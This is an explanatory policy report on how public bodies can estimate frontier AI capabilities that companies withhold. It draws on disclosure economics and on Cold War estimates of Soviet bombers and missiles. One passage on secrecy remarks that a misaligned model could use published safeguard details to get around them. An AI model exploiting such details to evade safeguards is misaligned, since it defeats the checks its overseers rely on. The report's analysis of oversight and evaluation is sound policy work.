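# How public bodies can assess frontier AI capabilities held under commercial secrecy

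## What is hidden, who knows it, and how a government could find out

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some laws identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for example 10^26. Governments want to know what the models can do because some of their abilities could affect public safety, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies hold most of the evidence. They publish part of it and keep the rest as a commercial secret, and their employees have often signed non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to talk about it.

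According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, the public and governments have limited knowledge of how companies develop, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models, especially systems that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic, one of these companies, acknowledges in the summary to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

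### Released and internal models

An internal model is one that a company has trained or uses itself but has not released for customers or the public to use. Every released model starts out as an internal one and can stay internal for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before the launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, six weeks after its first internal use, according to the dates in the model's *System Card* (2026).

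Companies may never release some models. A model that speeds up AI research would also speed up competitors' research if it were released, so its maker has a reason to keep it internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such a model internal and only 20% expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, and some interviewees said that the need to earn money, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy.

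The version that staff use often differs from the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also have access to the company's private code and permission to launch training runs. Staff can keep adjusting it from week to week without a version number to mark the changes. Internal use also leaves few traces, because it doesn't bring the user complaints, press coverage and independent analysis that follow a release whether or not the company wants them.

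The two categories can overlap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. Unlike the narrower definition, theirs covers models that are well known to the public but whose work for their developer is not.

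### Why a capability cannot be read off a file

A capability is something a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to do it. This can differ greatly from what the model usually does. For example, a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. A trained model is stored as a very long list of numbers that includes no inventory of its skills, so people have to test the model to find out what it can do. Bringing out a model's full capability in a test is called elicitation, and its methods include prompts, tools, further training and computing time.

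Work at the British government's AI Security Institute shows how much the computing time matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, than published tests allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual limit of about 64,000. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on that test and on others in mathematics, computing and hacking. The newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget understates each generation's abilities by more than the last.

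In one of the two set-ups, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which most users cannot do. But a hacker can get the same information from the target, because a break-in either works or fails. The researchers also kept their methods deliberately simple, so the results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolds (programs that guide another model through a task) to help a weaker model solve puzzles about who believes what. The best scaffolds fixed about 83% of the errors the weaker model had made on its own, without changing the model itself. An honest evaluator who tested only the bare model would have reported a much lower capability.

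A model's name also doesn't reliably tell a tester which model is answering. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company could route requests that triggered safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an outsider who put dangerous questions to Fable 5 may have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

Pretraining loss is the obvious training figure to use for assessing a model without testing it, but it can be a poor guide to capability. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and explained that the figure doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored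 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than the same company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

### Three states of ignorance

It follows that "the government does not know what the model can do" can describe three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the company knows and the government does not. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks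 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government in this position needs the right to see the private report but does not need its own laboratory.

A right to documents achieves little when the company has not tested its model's capabilities, or has tested them badly. Anthropic admitted in the system card for Mythos Preview that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. An official who had obtained all the company's files before that discovery would have received evaluations with the same oversights. The remedy in such cases is more testing, either by the government or by the company under a duty to meet a stated standard.

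Nobody can yet measure some capabilities well, including how much AI speeds up AI research, even though Anthropic had a number for it. Anthropic had earlier relied in part on a staff survey, which METR (2026) judged to be little evidence of the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far better access, to internal data as well as staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to put it together. Neither a subpoena nor another round of the same tests would narrow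 that range much. A public body can pay for research into better measures, but in the meantime it has to make decisions that are tolerable at both ends of the range.

### Why companies keep capabilities secret

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Much of the information that reveals a model's capabilities fits this definition. Charnock and colleagues note that how a company divides computing power between internal and public models could reveal its research strategy, and that naming a model's family could alert rivals to a training run long before release. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information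 that could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies also keep information secret to prevent theft and protect safety, and the public shares these interests. A foreign intelligence service can use a precise account of an unreleased model's hacking skill to decide what is worth stealing. Details of the safeguards help people get around them, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, could use such details too.

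Companies also have less respectable motives for secrecy. Admitting that their models work for long stretches with little human supervision could attract regulators, according to the same paper. A company raising money has reason to hide a disappointing model, or to let investors believe its model is better than it is.

A public body should accept the first group of reasons (competition, theft, safety) as grounds for not publishing information. They are poor grounds for withholding it from a government that can keep it secret. The law already makes this distinction in places. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, lets companies redact parts of their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security (FPF, *California's SB 53*). It also exempts the incident reports that companies send to the state from public records requests (DWT, 2025).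 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds the same distinction in the voluntary commitments that companies signed at Seoul in 2024, which provide for a public account and for more detail to trusted actors, including the company's home government. A public body should not defer to a company's wish to avoid regulators or impress investors, because secrecy for those reasons leaves the people entitled to judge the company with worse information.

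A government can't be assumed to keep a secret, and a company will want to know who reads what it hands over. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, found that staff at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were informally reporting to a White House office. That raised concerns about the centre's independence, and a company in a political dispute in Washington might well hesitate to give it confidential information.

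### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence are open to a public body, and they differ mainly in the access they need.

- Inference from outside works from released models, prices, hiring, chip purchases and the like, and needs no access to the company.
- Documents filed in confidence need a legal duty to file them and legal limits on who may see them afterwards.
- On-site examination needs a right to enter the company, read its internal records and question its staff.
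- Direct testing needs the model itself, preferably without its safeguards, and enough time and computing power to elicit its capabilities properly.
- Paid auditors need nearly as much access as government examiners would, while the government needs only their findings and some reason to trust them.
- Testimony from insiders needs no access to the company, only someone who knows the facts and can speak without losing a job or a lawsuit.

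Evaluators can have very different levels of access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model itself, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, but has little other information about it. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings and has comprehensive information about it. A model's failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence of safety at the lowest level and considerably better evidence at the highest.

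Imprecise evidence that is easy to gather is more useful than it might seem. Kwon and Casper observe that a power to demand material is useful only to an authority that already knows what to request and from whom. A rumour from an employee or an odd jump in a company's chip purchases may prove nothing about a model, but it can help an examiner decide which model to ask about.

### Overestimates and underestimates

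A public body can overestimate or underestimate a capability. If it overestimates, it restricts harmless products, spends money on defences against a nonexistent threat, and may push rivals into a race, as American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union did around 1960. It also loses credibility it will need later. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 as a precaution. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model harmless in hindsight and the concern reasonable at the time. That false alarm did little harm because it was one company's decision about one product, but the same mistake written into law would be harder to undo.

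A government that underestimates a model's capabilities has less time to prepare for them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and anyone who had planned on that result would have had very little time to repair vulnerable software. In the United States, President Trump rescinded an order on his first day in office that had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and to report on those with potential military uses. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was preparing to vet new models before release, and Mythos had been the first to "trigger panic". It is impossible to say whether the cancelled reports would have given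 earlier warning, but the administration had given up one of the few formal channels for receiving one.

Evidence about a model's capabilities tends to be biased. Tests mostly underestimate capabilities because testers lack time, tools or skill, but they overestimate them when the model has seen the answers in training. A company's own account can understate or overstate them, depending on whether it is addressing its regulator or its investors.

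## What theory says about silence, disclosure and inspection

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what to infer when someone who knows more than you do, and may gain from keeping quiet, stays silent. Most of their examples concern a seller who wants to impress buyers. A company facing a regulator often wants its AI model to look too weak to be worth restricting, and the same results then apply in reverse.

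Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 1 and that every value is equally likely. The regulator estimates each company's capability as best it can and treats companies with higher estimates more strictly, so each company wants a low estimate.

### Why silence should give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The law forbids lies but allows vague claims. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by promising "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so even a monopolist ends up revealing the true number.

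Economists call this unravelling. Suppose that at first only companies below 0.2 on the capability scale show their test results. The silent companies average 0.6, so the regulator assigns 0.6 to each of them, and a company at 0.3 would do better to show its results. Once every company below 0.6 has done so, the silent average rises to 0.8, and companies up to 0.8 follow. The least capable company in any silent group is below the group's average and gains by showing its results, so the process continues to the top of the scale.

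Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result and suggested a regulated firm dealing with its regulator as one case where it might apply. The listener assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Under these conditions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing if lying is already illegal.

The conditions are demanding, though. Evidence must cost nothing to show or check, and the listener must be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the seller reports the most favourable pieces. If a regulator could take in only ten of an AI company's forty test results, the company would report the ten that showed the weakest capabilities.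 The regulator should assume that the other thirty showed capabilities at least as strong as the strongest of those ten.

Unravelling is often incomplete in practice, according to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026). For example, makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. AI developers can likewise choose which benchmark results to publish.

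### When disclosure is costly

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied disclosure that costs the company something, such as the expense of proving a claim or the value of what rivals learn. This cost, c, is measured in the same units as the regulator's estimate.

Let t be the capability at which a company is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Companies above t stay silent. They are spread evenly between t and 1, so the regulator's estimate for each of them is (1 + t)/2. A company at t that discloses gets an estimate of t and also pays c. Indifference means that the two outcomes are equally bad:

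t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c.

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 and the top fifth of companies stay silent. The regulator assigns each of them 0.9. A company at 0.95 would bear 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 if it disclosed, which is more than 0.9, so it stays silent. If c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general equation for the original case, in which the seller wants to look good. On this scale, the equation implies that sellers below 2c stay silent.

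The regulator still knows that every silent company is in the top fifth. But it can't tell a company at 0.81 from one at 0.99, and these are the companies it most needs to tell apart.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that firms disclose more when the evidence is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. Research into better capability tests could therefore lead firms to volunteer more evidence, as well as making that evidence more useful.

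Companies as a group have a reason to resist this. Disclosure raises the regulator's estimates for some and lowers them for others but leaves the average at 0.5, so the industry bears the cost of disclosing and gains nothing. Smith points out that a firm in this position would rather commit in advance never to disclose. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that his analysis offered no support for making it mandatory, though he warned that this seemed to depend on misrepresentation being impossible. He was studying the quality of goods for sale, whereas a dangerous AI model can also harm people who never bought it, which strengthens the case for mandatory disclosure.

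### When a company may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use because outsiders can't be sure a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

Suppose that half of all companies have tested their AI models and half have not, and that disclosure is free. Untested companies have to stay silent, and their average capability is 0.5. Tested companies above some threshold t choose to stay silent too. They make up (1 − t)/2 of all companies and average (1 + t)/2. The regulator can't separate the two groups, so its estimate for any silent company is the average over both:

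[½ × ½ + ½(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [½ + ½(1 − t)] = (2 − t²)/(4 − 2t).

A tested company at the threshold is assigned t if it discloses and this average if it does not. Setting the two equal gives t² − 4t + 2 = 0, so t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Tested companies above 0.59 stay silent, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from untested ones. It therefore assigns them 0.59, although their true average is about 0.79.

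Testing more companies reduces concealment only slowly. If a share p of companies is untested, the same steps give t = 1/(1 + √p). The top 24% of tested companies still hide their results when 10% of companies are untested, and the top 9% still do when only 1% are.

A legal duty to hand over test results does not solve this problem, because a company can say it has none. If officials could enforce the duty perfectly, silence would mean that a company had not tested, and the regulator would assign it 0.5. Companies that tested would also average 0.5, since they would have to reveal high results along with low ones. Testing would cost money and gain the company nothing, so a cautious company would prefer not to test. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can gain from testing because it can show a low result and hide a high one. A duty to disclose may therefore reduce the amount of evidence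 that exists.

If companies have a duty to test, and officials can confirm that every company ran the tests, p falls to zero, silence can only mean a bad result, and unravelling works again. The duty needs a quality standard, because a company that runs a weak test can truthfully report a low score. The British experiments with larger token budgets showed how much a test can miss.

*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) observes that a company's silence looks the same from outside whether it fears its rivals or never tested. Stronger secrecy rules may persuade a company that fears its rivals to disclose, but they do nothing about one that never tested. An official should therefore ask which tests the company ran, and when, before asking for the scores.

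### Claims that nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that companies can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. However, much of what they tell officials is assertion, such as the claim that the next AI model will be only slightly better at hacking. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. If companies always want officials to estimate their models' capabilities as low as possible, cheap talk conveys no information, because every company would say whatever produced the lowest estimate.

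*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and that communication improves as their interests converge. Suppose a company wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth but no lower, because it also wants the government to be ready for an attack. It can't credibly report an exact figure, since a company at 0.8 would say 0.7. But it can credibly say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", which the regulator reads as 0.35 and 0.85. A company at exactly 0.7 would like an estimate of 0.6, halfway between the two, so weaker companies prefer the first statement and stronger ones the second. If the company instead wants an estimate 0.25 below the truth, even these broad statements stop being credible.

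AI companies also talk to investors, who reward high capability. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses this kind of problem using the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union. In private, the firm would exaggerate its financial health to the bond rater and its poverty to the union, so neither should believe it. A public statement can be credible because exaggerating in either direction would hurt the firm with one of the two audiences.

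Whether a company describes its AI model truthfully in public depends on how much it would gain from investors and lose to restrictions if everyone believed the model was strong. Suppose that a company with a strong model would gain 10 and lose 6. A company with a weak model would also lose 6 but gain only 3, because customers would soon notice the weakness. Both companies then do best by telling the truth. If the loss from restrictions were 12, both would claim to be weak, and if it were 2, both would claim to be strong. In private, each company can tell investors that its model is strong and the regulator that it is weak. An official who hears a modest account in private should therefore compare it with the company's pitch to investors.

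A firm's disclosures also reach its competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* describes Frank Gigler's 1994 analysis of a firm that needs to raise money. News of strong demand raises the firm's share price but encourages a rival to produce more. Claims the firm makes privately to investors or to the rival convey no useful information, but public claims can convey a rough range for demand.

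A second audience can also prevent honest communication, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it. The risk of subversion is one reason to let companies speak to a government in confidence.

### What a promise of confidentiality buys

Confidentiality is most useful for evidence that officials can check, because it lowers c, the cost of disclosure. Suppose publishing test results costs a company 0.1, mainly because rivals read them, and filing them in confidence costs 0.02. The threshold 1 − 2c then rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the silent share falls from 20% to 4%. Confidential filing therefore gives the regulator more information but the public less.

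When a company makes claims without evidence, the benefit of making them privately depends on what the company wants. If the company and the government both want to keep a model from being stolen, the company can speak more frankly in private because the people who made frankness dangerous can't hear. If the company just wants to seem less capable than it is, privacy gives the regulator no new reason to believe it and removes any pressure from investors against understating its capabilities.

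The promise of confidentiality fails if the government may later use the material against the company. In the worked example, the regulator's suspicion harms a company whether or not it discloses, but a document adds proof that officials could use in a prosecution or pass to another agency. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes litigation and regulators' later reactions among the costs of disclosure. If companies put the expected harm from such uses at 0.15, the total cost of filing in confidence is 0.17 and the threshold drops to 0.66. About a third of companies then stay silent, more than when their only worry was that rivals would read published results.

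A company's willingness to disclose depends on how it expects the information to be used, so an assurance that the next administration can withdraw is worth little. Statutory limits on who may see a filing, and for what purpose, are worth more. No government can sensibly promise to ignore what it learns, because it collects the evidence to act on it. It could promise to respond to the capability without punishing the company for disclosing it. For instance, it might require stronger safeguards for a dangerous AI model but bar prosecutors from using a truthful filing to fine the company over the facts reported in it. The drawback is that some real violations would go unpunished.

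The threat of regulation can also lead firms to disclose evidence, though usually not much. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) found that firms facing stricter rules mostly volunteer just enough to prevent them. In many cases this works only if some firms disclose more than others, so each firm is tempted to leave the extra disclosure to its competitors.

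### Deterring a false report

Once the law demands a report, a company can file a false one. If it cares only about expected money, it will be deterred when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

Suppose that hiding a capability saves a company $200 million by avoiding a delay to a release. The regulator inspects one report in five and catches half of the false ones it inspects. The chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter a false report. With a penalty of $500 million, the company would expect to gain $200 million and lose $50 million, so it would file a false report.

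The regulator could make the $500 million penalty sufficient by inspecting every report, which would raise the chance of detection to 0.5 and the expected loss to $250 million. Without those extra inspections, a separate 40% chance that an employee reveals the lie would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 and the expected loss to $230 million. Inspection cannot make a penalty sufficient if it is smaller than the gain from lying, so where a statute caps fines at a low figure, deterrence has to come from other losses, such as losing government contracts or permission to sell.

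These calculations assume that the company keeps its gain after it is caught. If it loses the gain, the penalty at the original 10% chance of detection must exceed $1.8 billion, only slightly less than $2 billion.

The inspector's skill is the hardest factor to estimate. If a company's engineers need three weeks to bring out a capability, an inspector with two days will probably miss it, and the chance of detection may stay close to zero however often inspectors visit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms to banks that game their stress tests, and treats when to inspect and what to look for as open questions for economists.

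Success also weakens an inspectorate. If every company reports honestly, inspectors find nothing wrong, and a finance ministry will ask why it pays for inspections. Once the agency cuts back, companies have a reason to lie again. A legislature can guard against this by fixing the number of inspections in advance and having the targets chosen at random.

### Where the assumptions fit AI companies badly

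In Grossman's example, buyers could see the size of the box and knew that the seller had counted the apples. A regulator often has neither advantage. Nobody knows the upper limit of what a new AI model can do, and its developer may have measured its capabilities incorrectly. Officials may not even know that an internal model exists, in which case the developer's silence about it gives them no reason for suspicion.

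Extreme scepticism also needs legal force. Assuming the worst about a silent company changes its behaviour only if the regulator can act on that assumption. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that the regulator must prove non-compliance, but trade-secret protection often prevents it from getting the information it needs to do so. The company then loses little by staying silent, and unravelling never starts. A rule that forbids release until the company has filed satisfactory evidence shifts the burden of proof to the company, but it does not cover models that the company never intends to release.

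The even scale from 0 to 1 is another simplification. There are only a few frontier companies, so the regulator can only guess at the average danger among the silent ones. The dangers may also include a small chance of something far worse than anything yet seen. This could help the regulator, but only if it takes the extreme cases seriously. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when extreme bad outcomes are common enough, full disclosure can still occur even though disclosure is costly. However small the silent group becomes, its average danger stays far above that of its weakest member, so that member still gains by disclosing.

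Checking a company's test results is expensive too. Grossman's solution for claims that are too expensive to verify was a warranty. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. An AI company could similarly accept liability if criminals use its model in a serious attack. A company confident that its model is weak would expect to pay little. Liability is a less convincing solution for the worst attacks, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and investigators might never establish which model the attackers used.

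Finally, the theory treats disclosure as a one-time event, but companies that deal with the same people for years may disclose more. Managers of listed companies publish forecasts of poor earnings more often than the classic theories predict, and Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. AI companies will face the same few agencies with each new model, so a reputation for honest reporting could be worth more to them than one favourable estimate. That incentive weakens when a company thinks a single model could decide its future.

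## Estimates made from outside: Soviet bombers, missiles and germ weapons

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies had to estimate what weapons the Soviet Union had, although it told them almost nothing and they had no power to question it. They set out their agreed conclusions in National Intelligence Estimates, with dissents in the footnotes. The CIA has since released many of these estimates, along with figures for what the Soviet Union really had, so readers can check how accurate they were. In the 1950s the agencies forecast several times too many bombers and then far too many missiles. Later they missed most of a large germ-weapons programme.

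### The bomber gap

In 1954 the Soviet Union showed a new four-engined jet bomber that the Americans called the Bison and thought nearly as capable as their own B-52. Alarm followed in July 1955, when American air attachés watched a fly-past at Moscow's Aviation Day. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection that the CIA published, reprints a chapter on the episode by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The attachés reported ten Bisons, then a formation of nine, then nine more. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed as had flown, which would make 56.

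*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's history of the period, gives a different account, in which the same ten aircraft seem to have flown round the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. Kaplan notes that analysts suggested this explanation years later and that nobody ever confirmed it, but writers often repeat it as a proven trick.

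The forecasts rested more on estimates of factory output than on the fly-past. All the Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow, and Air Force analysts tried to calculate how many it could build. They took its floor space from wartime German aerial photographs and added the extensions that attachés reported. They then worked out the most efficient use of that space and assumed two shifts of workers. They also applied the "learning curve", the rate at which American aircraft makers had found output to grow with practice, and assumed that a second plant would open once the first reached its peak. They arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, which matched the number Moscow would need to hit its presumed targets, according to American targeting studies.

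All this work on floor space and shifts measured what the plant could build. The number of aircraft it would build also depended on a second factor:

new bombers = factory capacity × share of capacity in use.

The analysts had some evidence for the capacity, but they put the share close to 1 based only on a belief that Soviet leaders wanted an intercontinental bomber force as soon as possible.

In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet air force had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower propeller-driven bomber. They forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. In the text, which the CIA history reprints, the estimators acknowledged that they could not judge the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and that they had based their production estimates on Soviet capabilities and requirements as well as intelligence. They also warned that Soviet leaders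 might decide to concentrate on missiles instead.

The forecast was for 700 heavy bombers, but the Soviet fleet never grew to much more than a quarter of that. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total, apparently because it was never satisfied with the aircraft, and kept about 100 Bears in service for the rest of the Cold War.

#### What corrected the estimate

Economists at the CIA found the first serious flaw in the bomber estimate. They had no authority to analyse military forces, but they were allowed to estimate Soviet military spending, which gave them access to the bomber data. They knew from other industries how much factory markings can reveal. In photographs of Bisons taken near the Fili plant, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left no time for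 the plant to have built the missing aircraft. The economists concluded that the plant was making Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its production figure was about twice what it should have been.

Air Force analysts replied that the sample was small and that the economists were arguing from aircraft they had not seen. The objection was reasonable, and photographs of the airfields could help answer it. In three weeks of June and July 1956, the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The CIA's history of the programme (1992) records that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and that none of them had any Bisons. The agencies knew of about 25 home bases, so the pictures could not prove that there were no Bisons elsewhere, but they made the Air Force's claim of almost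 100 very hard to believe. The White House used them to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s.

Even so, the official estimates stayed too high until the end of 1957, partly because of secrecy. The CIA could not tell Congress about the U-2, so when it produced lower figures in November 1956 without naming a source, some members suspected that someone had rigged either the old numbers or the new ones. Many of the agency's own analysts were not cleared to see the U-2's photographs. The agencies were also reluctant to admit error. Kaplan argues that they dropped the bomber forecast only when Soviet missile successes let them say that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles, so they did not have to change their view of its aims.

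The Air Force had the most to gain from the high figures, because a large Soviet bomber fleet would justify a large American one and a bigger share of the defence budget. Army intelligence officers, whose service competed for the same money, sided with the CIA's economists.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American agencies responded in December with Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-10-57, published as the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The agencies were so open about what they didn't know that a reader can follow, almost step by step, how they turned Soviet capacity into a forecast.

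The agencies had evidence of four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Two had carried satellites, and the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite launches. The estimators wrote that they did not know which factories were working on the missile. They had no direct evidence of preparations to produce it in quantity or of launch sites for it, but they knew that Soviet industry had the skills and facilities needed to produce it.

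They therefore asked whether the Soviet economy could support a force of 500 missiles at 50 sites, figures they said they had "selected arbitrarily". They assumed that output would rise to about 40 missiles a month and that the total might exceed 700 with tests, training and spares included. They priced four ways of basing the force at between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and found that the Soviet Union could afford any of them.

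In the conclusions, however, the estimators said they believed Moscow would seek a "substantial" ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and a footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. They expected the first ten prototypes to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year later and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. According to later figures in Bird and Bird, the Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1960 and 38 in mid-1962. Even at the two missiles per launcher that the estimators had planned on, 38 launchers would mean only 76 missiles.

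Almost every sentence in the estimate is reasonable on its own. It says that Moscow "could" have 500 missiles, and separately predicts that Moscow would build as fast as possible. A minister or senator who read the two together would naturally expect 500 missiles. According to Kaplan, even the number was suspect, because Air Force intelligence had taken the 500 from the failed bomber forecast and applied it to missiles.

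Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev declared that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. He could say this whether or not it was true, because nobody outside the country could check it. Four months later a CIA paper treated the claim as fact, according to two of the agency's analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose essay Bird and Bird also reprint.

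#### Disagreement without evidence

The rate of missile tests was better evidence. Radar and other sensors could detect long-range launches, and an outside panel advising the CIA had expected 30 to 40 by the summer of 1959, but there had been 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash effort.

They still derived their numbers from factories. In the estimate completed in February 1960, the forecast ranged from the output of one plant to the output of two. By August the agencies could not agree on a forecast, and they printed three competing programmes and 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual services. The table compares the agencies' forecasts of operational launchers with the numbers that later analysis established. The CIA's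 own forecast for mid-1961 comes from its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

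The Army and Navy came closest, but their figure for mid-1961 was still more than ten times too high. It is not clear that they deserve much credit, because Bird and Bird find little evidence for any of the three programmes beyond a few flight tests and rough guesses at factory capacity. The Army and Navy also competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them an interest in a low estimate and the Air Force an interest in a high one.

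By then the argument was about how to prove a negative. The Air Force maintained that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed, and U-2s had missed large parts of the country. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, reasoned from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need perhaps half a million construction workers and a great many factories, and that so large an effort could not plausibly have left no trace. His argument was sound, but it could not settle the matter. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped.

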